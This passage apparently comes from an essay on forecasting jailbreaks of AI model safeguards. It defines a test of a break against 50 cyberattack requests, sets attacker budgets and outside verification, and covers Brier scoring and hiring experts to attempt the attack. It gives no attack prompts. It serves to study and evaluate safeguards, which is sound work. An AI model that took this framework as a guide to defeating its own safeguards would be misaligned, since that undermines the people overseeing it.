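| Harm | Cyberattacks, using 50 requests that the developer has not seen |
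| Severity | One jailbreak that gets complete, accurate answers to at least 40 of the 50 |
| Attacker's budget | Three experts with 100 working hours in total, $5,000 for computing and no inside information |
| Verifier | A named outside laboratory that repeats the attack |
| Period | 90 days from release |
| Interruptions | If the developer withdraws the model, the clock stops until it returns |

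The budget should match the attacker the forecaster has in mind. For a novice, Clymer and colleagues' limits of less than $30,000 and at least two weeks of effort would be a reasonable choice. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts attackers partly by how long they pursue a goal. It cites data from the security company Mandiant in which about 42% of intruders spent a week or less inside their victims' systems, and about 12% spent more than six months. These times leave out preparation, so they can't be used to set a budget for finding jailbreaks, but they show why a single figure won't represent every attacker.

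The simplest way to score an answer is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. If someone gives a 70% chance of a break and a break occurs, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If none occurs, it is 0.49. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. One answer is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so forecasters should answer the same question for many releases.

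To forecast a lag, people can estimate the probability that the safeguard will be broken within 7, 30 and 90 days. These estimates give three points on a survival curve, and each can be scored separately. If observation ends on day 40 with the safeguard unbroken, the first two can be scored, but not yet the third.

Scoring forecasts of catastrophe this way would take far too long. If no large epidemic happens in 2028, forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% will both score very well, although one is five times the other. Questions about jailbreaks and repairs can resolve within months, so they are a better check on whether a forecaster understands safeguards.

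A forecasting question about a safeguard also needs someone to attempt the attack. If the question is only whether anyone will report a jailbreak within 90 days, the answer could be "no" because the safeguard is strong, because nobody skilled tried, or because a non-disclosure agreement stopped the finder from reporting it. Whoever writes the question should therefore hire the three experts before the forecasts open and commit to publishing the result.
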